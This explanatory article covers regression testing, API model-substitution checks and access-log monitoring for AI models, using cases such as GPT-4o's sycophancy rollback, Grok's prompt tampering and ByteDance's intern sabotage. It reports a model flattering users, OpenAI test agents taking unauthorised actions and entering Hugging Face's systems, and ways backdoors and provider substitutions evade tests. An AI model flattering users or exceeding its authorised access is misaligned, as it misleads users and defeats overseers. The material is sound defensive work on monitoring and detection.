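| Expert testers: experienced staff talk to the model at length | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

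OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A team can easily find such gaps by checking that each of its own rules has at least one test.

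The managers released the update because its numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. Users who enjoy flattery would reward it both in training and in the test.

### What a regression suite needs

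When the bank compares the old and new versions of its chat assistant on its fixed questions, it should give both the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words). Any consistent difference in their answers then comes from the new version.

Every failure that reaches customers should become a permanent test. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. The bank could test for sycophancy with pairs of questions, such as one in which a customer asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and another in which the customer says they have already decided to and are thrilled. A sound assistant gives the same warning both times, so staff can measure sycophancy by how much weaker the second warning is.

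Staff also need to compare individual answers, because an average can hide large changes in both directions. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 55 |

The score rises from 90.0% to 90.5%, yet the model now gets 40 questions wrong that it used to get right. Some of these errors will be due to chance, since the model's wording varies, but if 15 of the 40 concern stolen cards, the bank has a problem that the average doesn't show.

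Some changes in a model's behaviour do not affect its test scores at all. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Investigators later compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to score the versions with creatures higher. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as other answers. The habit also spread to answers without that personality. Counting words in the old and new models' answers could have shown the rise before release, and would also find a sudden increase in compliments.

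The bank should decide in advance which test results will stop a release. It might reject a version if the average score falls by more than one point, if the model fails any question on a short list of essential ones, or if two of the bank's five expert testers object. Without such rules, people have to weigh a vague worry against good numbers while a finished update is waiting. OpenAI now treats problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

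A more recent update shows how much depends on the version chosen for comparison. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that it made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. Measured against August the update is progress, and measured against the version it replaced it is a regression. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter, and these scores also fell:

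| Test | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

OpenAI published these results itself, in keeping with its 2025 promise to explain the known limitations of small updates. But it published no comparative results for flattery, as the website Mixed pointed out, so outsiders can see what the update made worse but not how much it achieved.

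If engineers can see every test question, they tend to adjust the model until it passes, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model will handle other questions. The bank could keep a fifth of its questions from the engineers and run them only for the final decision. It would have to replace these from time to time, since the engineers learn something about them from each decision.

Even a good suite will miss some faults, so the bank should release a new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a small first stage, but OpenAI then released the update to everyone within two days and monitored it closely only afterwards, over the weekend. A pause at a few per cent would have exposed far fewer people. OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes let volunteers try a version first. The users in the A/B test liked the update,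 so staging helps only if staff read conversations and complaints during the pause.

When the bank restores an earlier version of a model, it also needs the system prompt and settings it used with that version. Engineers often tune a prompt for one model, and an older model may behave differently with a prompt written for its successor.

### Worse answers from the same model

Most regression tests run before a release, on the test team's machines. Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of faults in the systems that ran the models. Anthropic attributed the problem to "infrastructure bugs alone" in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). If that is right, nobody had altered the weights, and a digest check would have passed throughout.

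One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers changed how they spread work across servers, which made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message misdirected.

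A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. In practice, the bad answers were spread less evenly, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Some people therefore had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other.

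The other two faults came from changes made on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so a user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The other affected the step in which the software finds the most probable next tokens and chooses among them at random. Anthropic used an approximate search to save time, and in some circumstances it returned completely wrong results. If "Paris" had a probability of 97% and the search missed it, the model would continue with an unlikely alternative.

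This last fault had been present for months. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They traced the problem to some steps calculating with fewer digits than others. Probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4005 both become roughly 0.4004 in the 16-bit format but stay distinct in the 32-bit format, so two steps can rank different tokens first. In August the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the faulty search. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and the result could change with debugging tools on. Anthropic now uses an exact search, which is slightly slower.

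Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial release to small groups missed all three faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not spoil the final answer. It also says the evaluations were too noisy to detect small drops in the score. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and a quarter of those get a wrong answer, the average score falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since built more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

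Users noticed the problem before the tests detected it, but complaints are also unreliable. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. People had apparently become used to better models. A company that receives more complaints therefore needs a fixed set of tests to find out whether its model or its users' expectations have changed.

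### A line in the prompt, April 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change in 2026 | Intended effect | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Faster answers | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
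| 26 March: delete old reasoning once after an hour's idleness | Cheaper resumption | A bug deleted it at every later turn, so the model lost track of its reasons | 10 April |
| 16 April: a system-prompt line limiting the length of replies | Less verbose answers | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

The length limit is the closest parallel to GPT-4o, because a test suite with too few kinds of task again passed a harmful change. Anthropic tested the limit for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The deletion bug got through human and automated code review and several layers of tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

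Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also roll out changes that might make the model less capable gradually, with a waiting period. Anthropic had already used trial groups in 2025, so the main advance is that prompt edits now have to pass tests like those for a new model.

### Going round the gate: Grok

A release gate tests only the changes that people send through it. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had circumvented the company's review process. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South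 Africa's racial* (2025) reports that an employee was responsible, but xAI has not said who it was or how they avoided review.

Almost any regression test would have caught this, since a handful of questions about business software or sport would have drawn answers about South Africa, but the change went live without being tested. An alarm on the prompt file might have worked if it went off whenever anyone except the release system wrote to the file.

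xAI had received a warning three months earlier. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, without asking anyone for confirmation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Users could read Grok's prompt at the time, and xAI reversed the change after some of them pointed it out. After the May incident xAI promised to publish the prompts on GitHub, to make sure that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

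Grok's instructions changed again in July, this time through a software update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code on 7 July had restored obsolete instructions. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, one of which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

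Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line was missing from xAI's public history of its prompts. xAI updated that history by hand, so it could differ from what Grok received. Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Other companies publish less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found no transparency about system prompts for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama. Anthropic published its prompts and promised to log changes, but left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

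A team can avoid xAI's discrepancy by treating the weights, prompt, templates, settings and serving code as one release, with one version number and one set of tests. The serving program can also log a digest of the assembled instructions with each answer, leaving out parts that vary, such as the date and the user's message. In July this digest would have changed as soon as the update went live, even though nobody had edited the prompt file.

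## Checking whether an API still serves the same model

A team that runs its own model can compute a digest of everything it serves. Many companies instead rent a model through an API, a service that receives text from their programs and sends text back. If the bank rented its model this way, it would have no file to hash and would have to judge the model by its answers.

Providers have reasons to change a model quietly. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists savings that customers can't see, such as serving a smaller or quantized model, cutting the reasoning short, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. Because even an unchanged model varies its wording, the bank has to collect many answers and test whether they differ more than chance would explain.

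### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether an API still serves the same model. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, collecting several answers to each prompt from both. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights running on the customer's own machine. For a closed model, the customer can only use the API's earlier answers, which can show that the service has changed but not that it served the right model to begin with.

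The distance between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference answers to a prompt, y and y′ are two API answers to the same prompt, E is the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, a reference answer and an API answer are about as similar as two answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. Gao and colleagues define k as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character.

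Suppose a customer asks each model four times to name a fruit. The reference copy returns "apple" every time, and the API returns "apple" once and "pear" three times. Let k be 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise. All pairs of reference answers match, three of the six pairs of API answers match, and 4 of the 16 mixed pairs match. The MMD is therefore 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce an MMD at least as large as the one observed. The customer pools all eight answers, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and computes the MMD for each division.

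| How the five apples divide | Number of ways | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 2 | 60 | −0.17 |

The MMD estimate can fall slightly below zero. Ten of the 70 divisions give an MMD of at least 1, so the p-value is 14%, and by the usual 5% cut-off the customer has no good evidence of a difference. If the API had answered "pear" all four times, the MMD would be 2, which only 2 of the 70 divisions would reach, for a p-value of 2.9%. Real tests have too many divisions to list, so a program tries a random sample of them.

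### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models at nine providers, covering 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider). They collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, for less than $1 per test. An endpoint failed only if it differed from Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Perplexity's answers varied less than the original's, which a different sampling setting could also cause, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI,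 whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the team did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference, and the researchers measured it on models they had quantized themselves:

| Model | Power against 4-bit weights | Power against 8-bit weights |
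|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 12% | 6% |

The test wrongly flagged unaltered models about 5% of the time, so a power of 6% or 8% is hardly better than no test. These figures come from comparing tokens. The commercial test had to compare characters because providers often return only text, and comparing characters lowers the power further.

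### Innocent causes of a difference

A provider, or even the developer, may openly choose to quantize a model. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, a description of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, states that the model has 4-bit weights by design, so a provider that serves it in 4 bits is serving the original.

Identical weights can also give different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. A machine that kept three significant digits would get 1,000 for (1,000 + 4) + 4, but 1,010 for 1,000 + (4 + 4). Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025)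 cites an experiment in which one large model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off.

This rules out the simplest check, which is to switch off randomness and compare the texts directly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 prompts on two open models, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those the researchers generated on their own machines.

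Sampling settings matter more. The best known, temperature, controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. Providers also apply penalties for repeated words and add their own system prompts, often without documenting either. Message templates can differ too. Gao and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date, and they could tell from token counts that the providers' templates did not.

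Moonshot met these problems when other companies began to serve its open Kimi models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors' use of tools was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of the complaints about odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. It also reports widespread differences between other companies' services and its own, and describes six checks for finding them:

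- whether the service enforces the right settings, which it must pass before the other checks begin
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a broader test of image input
- mathematics problems with very long answers, which can expose quantization damage that short tests hide
- whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format
- a full programming task

The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool test replays a fixed set of conversations and compares the vendor's tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's service competes with the vendors it grades, but Moonshot has published every check except the programming task, so anyone can repeat the rest. The checks also help vendors find unintentional mistakes. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*,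 an engineer who used the tool test on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, advises readers to use copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates newer than a particular commit.

### Allowing for honest settings

An equality test that compares an API with a single reference configuration may flag honest providers. Widening the range of acceptable answers to cover every reasonable configuration can let dishonest providers pass. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measured this for a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. Once the tests allowed for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, neither Gao and colleagues' method nor a rival one detected the substitution at all with 200 requests.

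TokenRhythm's own method relies on a difference between the two cases. A change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would find very surprising. The tester runs the claimed model on their own machine and scores each answer:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the t-th token (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance the surprisal would have if the token were sampled from the model. The program first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than honest configurations would produce.

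The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 situations, using 200 requests that cost under $0.16. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, even with 400 requests. That substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by the developer with its default settings. The researchers created all the substitutions themselves by mixing answers from two models, so they haven't yet caught a real provider substituting a model.

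Another method, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of changes in how much reasoning the same model did. A customer who had paid for more reasoning might want to know about such a change, but the flag would not show that the provider had swapped the model.

### Cheap tests for continuous monitoring

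One test covers one day, and repeating it every hour soon becomes expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for services that return token probabilities. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so they average them over several requests and compare two periods:

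S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test then gives the p-value, as in the fruit example.

The table compares three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. The middle column gives the chance that a method scores an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. The costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

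| Method | Ranks altered above unaltered | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 88% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67% | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 92% | $0.14 |

The researchers then followed 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year per endpoint, so they reported a change only when S jumped at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Two of the providers they contacted replied but would not share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may be trivial. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a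 gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text an API returns. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the output. To find such prompts, the program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It samples five of them 50 times each for reference, and three times each at every later check.

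If a tie still holds, a prompt's three samples will all agree by chance 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). This will happen on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), so it is strong evidence of a change. In the researchers' tests, this method ranked altered models above unaltered ones 90% of the time and cost $2.20 a year. Equality testing reached 88% and cost $67.

They found usable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. A program that requested the old model by name would have kept running without an error.

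A test can be even more sensitive if the provider cooperates. A model's random choices come from a number generator that starts from a seed. Karvonen and colleagues report that when the provider and the tester use the same seed and sampling procedure, more than 98% of their tokens match, and that the mismatches can be used to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For open models, a customer can do something similar without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random choices.

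### Providers that hide a substitution

A dishonest provider can counter all these tests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises test prompts and sends only those to the real model. Regular monitoring with the letter "x" would be easy to recognise. A provider can also stop returning token probabilities or substitute only some of the answers. When a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model, equality testing detected the substitution no better than chance.

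Other checks failed to detect quantization. Text classifiers were about 50% accurate at identifying whether an answer came from the original or a quantized model, and benchmark scores were nearly the same (78.2% and 77.8% for one Llama model on a general-knowledge test). Asking a model its name does not help either, since a quantized copy gives the same name. A provider can also make a different model identify itself as Llama by adding one line to the system prompt.

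Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the official services are expensive or unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting program, which sends specially designed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a fingerprint supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. Even so, some of the 187 papers may report results for models that their authors never used.

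Stronger guarantees need the provider's help. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area and sign a statement of which software and weights are inside, which gives the customer something close to a digest. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 3% with many simultaneous users. The provider has to adopt the system, and the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* proposes that providers commit to a configuration in advance and keep a record of each computation for others to check. Even an honest provider has little commercial reason to do either until customers ask for it.

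### How many prompts a test needs

The bank's accuracy tests, whether on an API or on its own new release, follow some simple arithmetic. Suppose the old version answers a share p₁ of questions correctly and the new one p₂. To detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, using separate random questions for each version, the bank needs about this many questions per version:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

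The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for 5% and 80%. For a drop from 90% to 88%, n is about 3,840.

Giving both versions the same questions reduces this, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If d is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, the bank needs about 7.85 × (d − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (p₁ − p₂)² questions. The last column below assumes the new version also corrects the old one's mistakes on 2% of the questions.

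| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Separate questions, per version | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 |
| 85% | 680 | 270 |
| 88% | 3,840 | 1,170 |
| 89% | 14,750 | 3,920 |

Halving the drop multiplies the number of questions needed to detect it by roughly three or four. A very large drop takes few questions to detect. About 13 would have distinguished Google's Gemini from the resellers' version, by the first formula.

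Serious failures need a different calculation, because the bank hopes to see none. If 300 random prompts produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. After n prompts without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

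Backdoors are even harder to detect. The bank's 10,000 regression questions had about a 1% chance of containing a trigger that occurs in one question in a million, and an equality test with 250 prompts has a 0.025% chance. For a 95% chance, the bank would need about 3 million prompts. These would cost less than $2,400 at the price TokenRhythm paid, but the bank would also need a program that could recognise the harmful answer among 3 million others without knowing what it looks like. An attacker could defeat even this by choosing a long random string as the trigger, because ordinary prompts would almost never contain it. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, which an API customer doesn't have.

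Tests on outputs therefore find broad changes easily but almost never find changes that appear only under rare conditions. Backdoors are a partial exception, because the training that adds one usually shifts the model's other answers slightly. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on program code measurably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, and the token-probability method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. If a provider replaced a clean model with a backdoored one, a customer who was already monitoring it might notice a change that day but not learn what it was. Fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights is much harder to detect. If the backdoor was already there when the customer took the first reference sample, later comparisons will show no change.

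## Monitoring access to files: ByteDance and Hugging Face

A customer who rents a model can judge it only by its answers, but a team that stores its own models can also record who opens, replaces or deletes them. This record doesn't depend on what a new file contains. Whether the new weights hold a carefully hidden backdoor or random noise, someone who replaces a checkpoint has to write a file at a particular time, from a particular machine and under a particular account.

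The access log also records changes that an intruder later undoes. Suppose someone swaps the bank's production model at midnight and restores the original at five in the morning. The digest checks at closing and opening time both succeed, as do the next day's regression tests, but the log contains two unexplained writes.

### How systems record access

The operating system can record access to files on an ordinary disk. On Linux, programs must ask the kernel, the core of the system, to open, rename or delete a file. An administrator can set the kernel's audit system to record these requests for a chosen folder. Each entry gives the time, the program, the account and whether the request succeeded. It also gives the identity with which the person first logged in, which stays the same if they later switch to an administrator's account. Investigators can use this identity to tell which user of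 a shared administrator account made the request.

To keep the log manageable, Linux records that a program opened a file for writing, but not each write. A program that opens a checkpoint and changes nothing leaves much the same entry as one that replaces every weight. The log therefore has to be used with digests, which show whether the contents changed.

Large datasets and models usually sit in object storage, a network service such as Amazon S3. The service handles every request, so it can log the account, the network address, the operation and the name of the file. By default, however, Amazon's audit service does not record reads and writes of individual files, and the customer must switch this on and pay for it. Unless the customer also switches on versioning, a write to an existing name destroys the old file, so a team that notices a suspicious write a month later cannot compare the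 new file with the old one.

A file-integrity checker computes the digests of stored files on a schedule and compares them with recorded values. Administrators have long used checkers such as Tripwire and AIDE to protect system files. A checker can find changes missing from the access log, such as corruption from a failing disk, but it can't identify who made a change. It is also slow on large models. At the speed Kliukovkin measured, 50 checkpoints of 140 GB each would take about 17 hours. It is sensible to check each model whenever a program loads it and have the checker go through the rest in the background.

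### A normal write and a suspect one

Here are two invented entries from the bank's storage log. The last row comes from the scheduler, the program that assigns training jobs to machines.

| | Normal entry | Suspect entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 14:00:07 | Saturday, 02:41:33 |
| Account | train-service | train-service |
| Network address | Training cluster | Staff laptops |
| Operation | Write | Write |
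| File | assistant-v8/step-12000 | assistant-v8/step-12000 |
| Size | 16.06 GB | 16.06 GB |
| Replaced an existing file | No | Yes |
| Training job running | Job 4127 | None |

The account, operation, file name and size are the same in both entries. The matching size is little evidence that the weights are unchanged, because file size depends on how many weights the model has and how the file stores them, not on their values. An alarm triggered only by unknown accounts would not have gone off.

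The replaced file is the strongest sign of trouble. A training job saves its checkpoint for step 12,000 once and does not need to save it again, so an overwritten checkpoint is nearly always worth investigating. The write also came from a laptop when no job was running. The bank's staff should keep both versions, compare their digests and find out who had the training service's credentials on a laptop.

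There may be an innocent explanation, such as an engineer borrowing the service's credentials to repair a faulty file because their own account lacked permission. Even so, the alarm has exposed a fault, since a person should not be able to act as the training service.

### Choosing the alarms

A rule against writes outside a training job works only if the monitoring program can query the scheduler. The bank can then also run more precise checks, such as whether job 4127 wrote only to its own folder.

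An attacker who has copied a dataset can write poisoned data that resembles it, so reads are worth monitoring even though they don't alter the data. Most employees open a few files at a time, whereas a training job reads the whole dataset. The bank could measure the share of a dataset that each account reads in a day and raise an alarm if an account that usually reads under 1% reads all of it. A thief could still copy the whole dataset by reading 2% a day for 50 days, so the monitoring program should also keep a running total over several months.

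Other alarms should protect the monitoring itself by going off when someone disables logging, deletes old versions or changes who may write to a folder. A burst of refused requests is also a useful sign of an intrusion, because intruders rarely know in advance which files they can reach. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to watch for service accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless person.

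### Keeping the log out of reach

If the bank's storage account also held the access log, anyone who took over the account could delete the entries about themselves. Each machine should therefore send its entries immediately to a separate system with different administrators. The monitored accounts need permission to add entries there, but not to change or remove them. Several cloud providers offer storage in which not even the owner can delete a file before a set date.

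The bank can also chain the entries together so that any alteration is visible. Each new digest covers both the new entry and the digest before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the n-th entry and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone alters entry 500 of 10,000, the digests from 500 onwards no longer match. An intruder could recompute those digests, so the bank has to copy the latest one elsewhere periodically. The copy then protects every entry made before it.

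None of this protects log entries that come from a machine an intruder already controls. The intruder can stop the machine from sending entries or make it send false ones. The bank can at least have each machine report every minute that it is still logging, and raise an alarm when a report does not arrive.

Monitoring may need to cover senior staff too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. A log kept under an executive's authority would be weak evidence against that executive.

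### False alarms and authorised users

Suppose the bank's storage handles 5 million requests a day and an alarm wrongly flags one in 100,000. That gives 50 false alarms a day, which take more than eight hours to review at ten minutes each. After a few weeks of harmless alarms, the reviewer may well dismiss a real one. Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce false alarms but also hide small intrusions. Checking each event against the scheduler and a list of approved maintenance usually works better, since it removes only the events that somebody can account for.

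A reviewer can also identify the cause of an alarm correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. On 27 June 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on security tasks in a closed research environment, a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. Responders correctly traced it to one of these tests, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents were already taking unauthorised actions, and two weeks later OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. After tracing the activity to an approved job, the responders also needed to ask whether the job should have been doing it.

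The same problem arises when employees misuse access they are supposed to have. If an engineer who is allowed to start training jobs adds poisoned data, the log shows only approved work. Once something else has revealed the damage, monitoring helps narrow down who could have caused it. To prevent the damage, the bank would need two-person approval for code as well as for data.

### The intern at ByteDance

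ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with its model training that summer. The statement followed a report that had circulated on the messaging service WeChat. The company said the interference had not affected online operations or other commercial projects (TechNode, 2024).

ByteDance then sued the intern, a doctoral student. TechNode (2024) reported in November that the company claimed he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. It asked the court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company mentioned the lawsuit in an internal disciplinary notice, and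 that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case.

These details all seem to come from ByteDance. Mo and Goh (2024) attribute the allegation of "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications" to a Chinese legal newspaper, which cited an internal ByteDance memo. The intern did not immediately reply to Mo and Goh's emails.

Online rumours claimed that the damage ran to millions of dollars and involved more than 8,000 graphics processors, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated". Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, lists another rumour, that the intern had used "a Hugging Face malware". ByteDance did not estimate the computing time lost. The sum it sued for is large for an incident that affected no official project, but failed research runs can be expensive, and the damages claimed may differ from the actual loss.

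These reports date from October and November 2024, before the court heard the case, so they do not show how it ended or whether the court accepted ByteDance's account.

If that account is right, the tampering went on over two months. Sabotage of training code could last that long because training runs often fail or give disappointing results for ordinary reasons, and a team will first suspect its own mistake. An access log would have shown the intern's account changing code, which may well have been part of his job.

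Digests would have helped more if he had altered the copy of the code on the training machines. Each job could compute the digest of its code when it starts and stop if it doesn't match the digest of a reviewed version. A team that suspects sabotage can also run the reviewed code on a separate set of machines. If the problem disappears, something in the original environment is responsible. Neither step would reveal a harmful change that a colleague had approved.

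### What Hugging Face's logs contained

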